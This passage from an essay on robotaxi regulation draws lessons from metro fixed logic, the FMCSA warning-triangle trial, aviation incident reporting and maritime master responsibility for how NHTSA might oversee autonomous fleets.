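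Fixed logic matters most when the surroundings are simple. A robotaxi company could write unchanging rules for a whole city, but the rules would still need a correct description of each scene. On line 14, engineers made scenes simple to describe by building walls and doors. A city could do something similar for a bus lane or an airport shuttle route, but vehicles limited to those routes couldn't reach most of the places people want a taxi to take them.

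Robotaxi developers can still prove that the parts of their software that resemble a metro's work correctly. These parts determine whether the doors may open, whether the car may move after a crash and which computer has control, and each has only a few possible states. But such a proof wouldn't have corrected the false information that Cruise's software had about its crash.

The triangle dispute is a useful model for regulators. FMCSA asked whether flashing lights were as safe as the triangles they would replace, published its reasons for refusing, allowed a limited trial with compulsory reports and then set precise conditions. NHTSA could follow the same steps for a single robotaxi function, such as letting a remote agent's answer override a car's decision to wait. The trial would have to be long enough to test the risk in question, unlike the ten hours of flashing lights in the triangle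 case.

Incident reporting is the easiest aviation practice to copy for robotaxis. European aviation law requires airlines and pilots to report many kinds of dangerous event, even when there is no crash, and NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976. Both are precedents for collecting reports of robotaxis' serious traffic violations as well as their crashes.

Shipping's practice of making a master responsible for a ship is harder to apply to robotaxis, because nobody can supervise dozens of cars closely enough to prevent a collision two seconds away. But one named person could be responsible for fleet decisions that allow more time, such as when to take the cars off the freeway.
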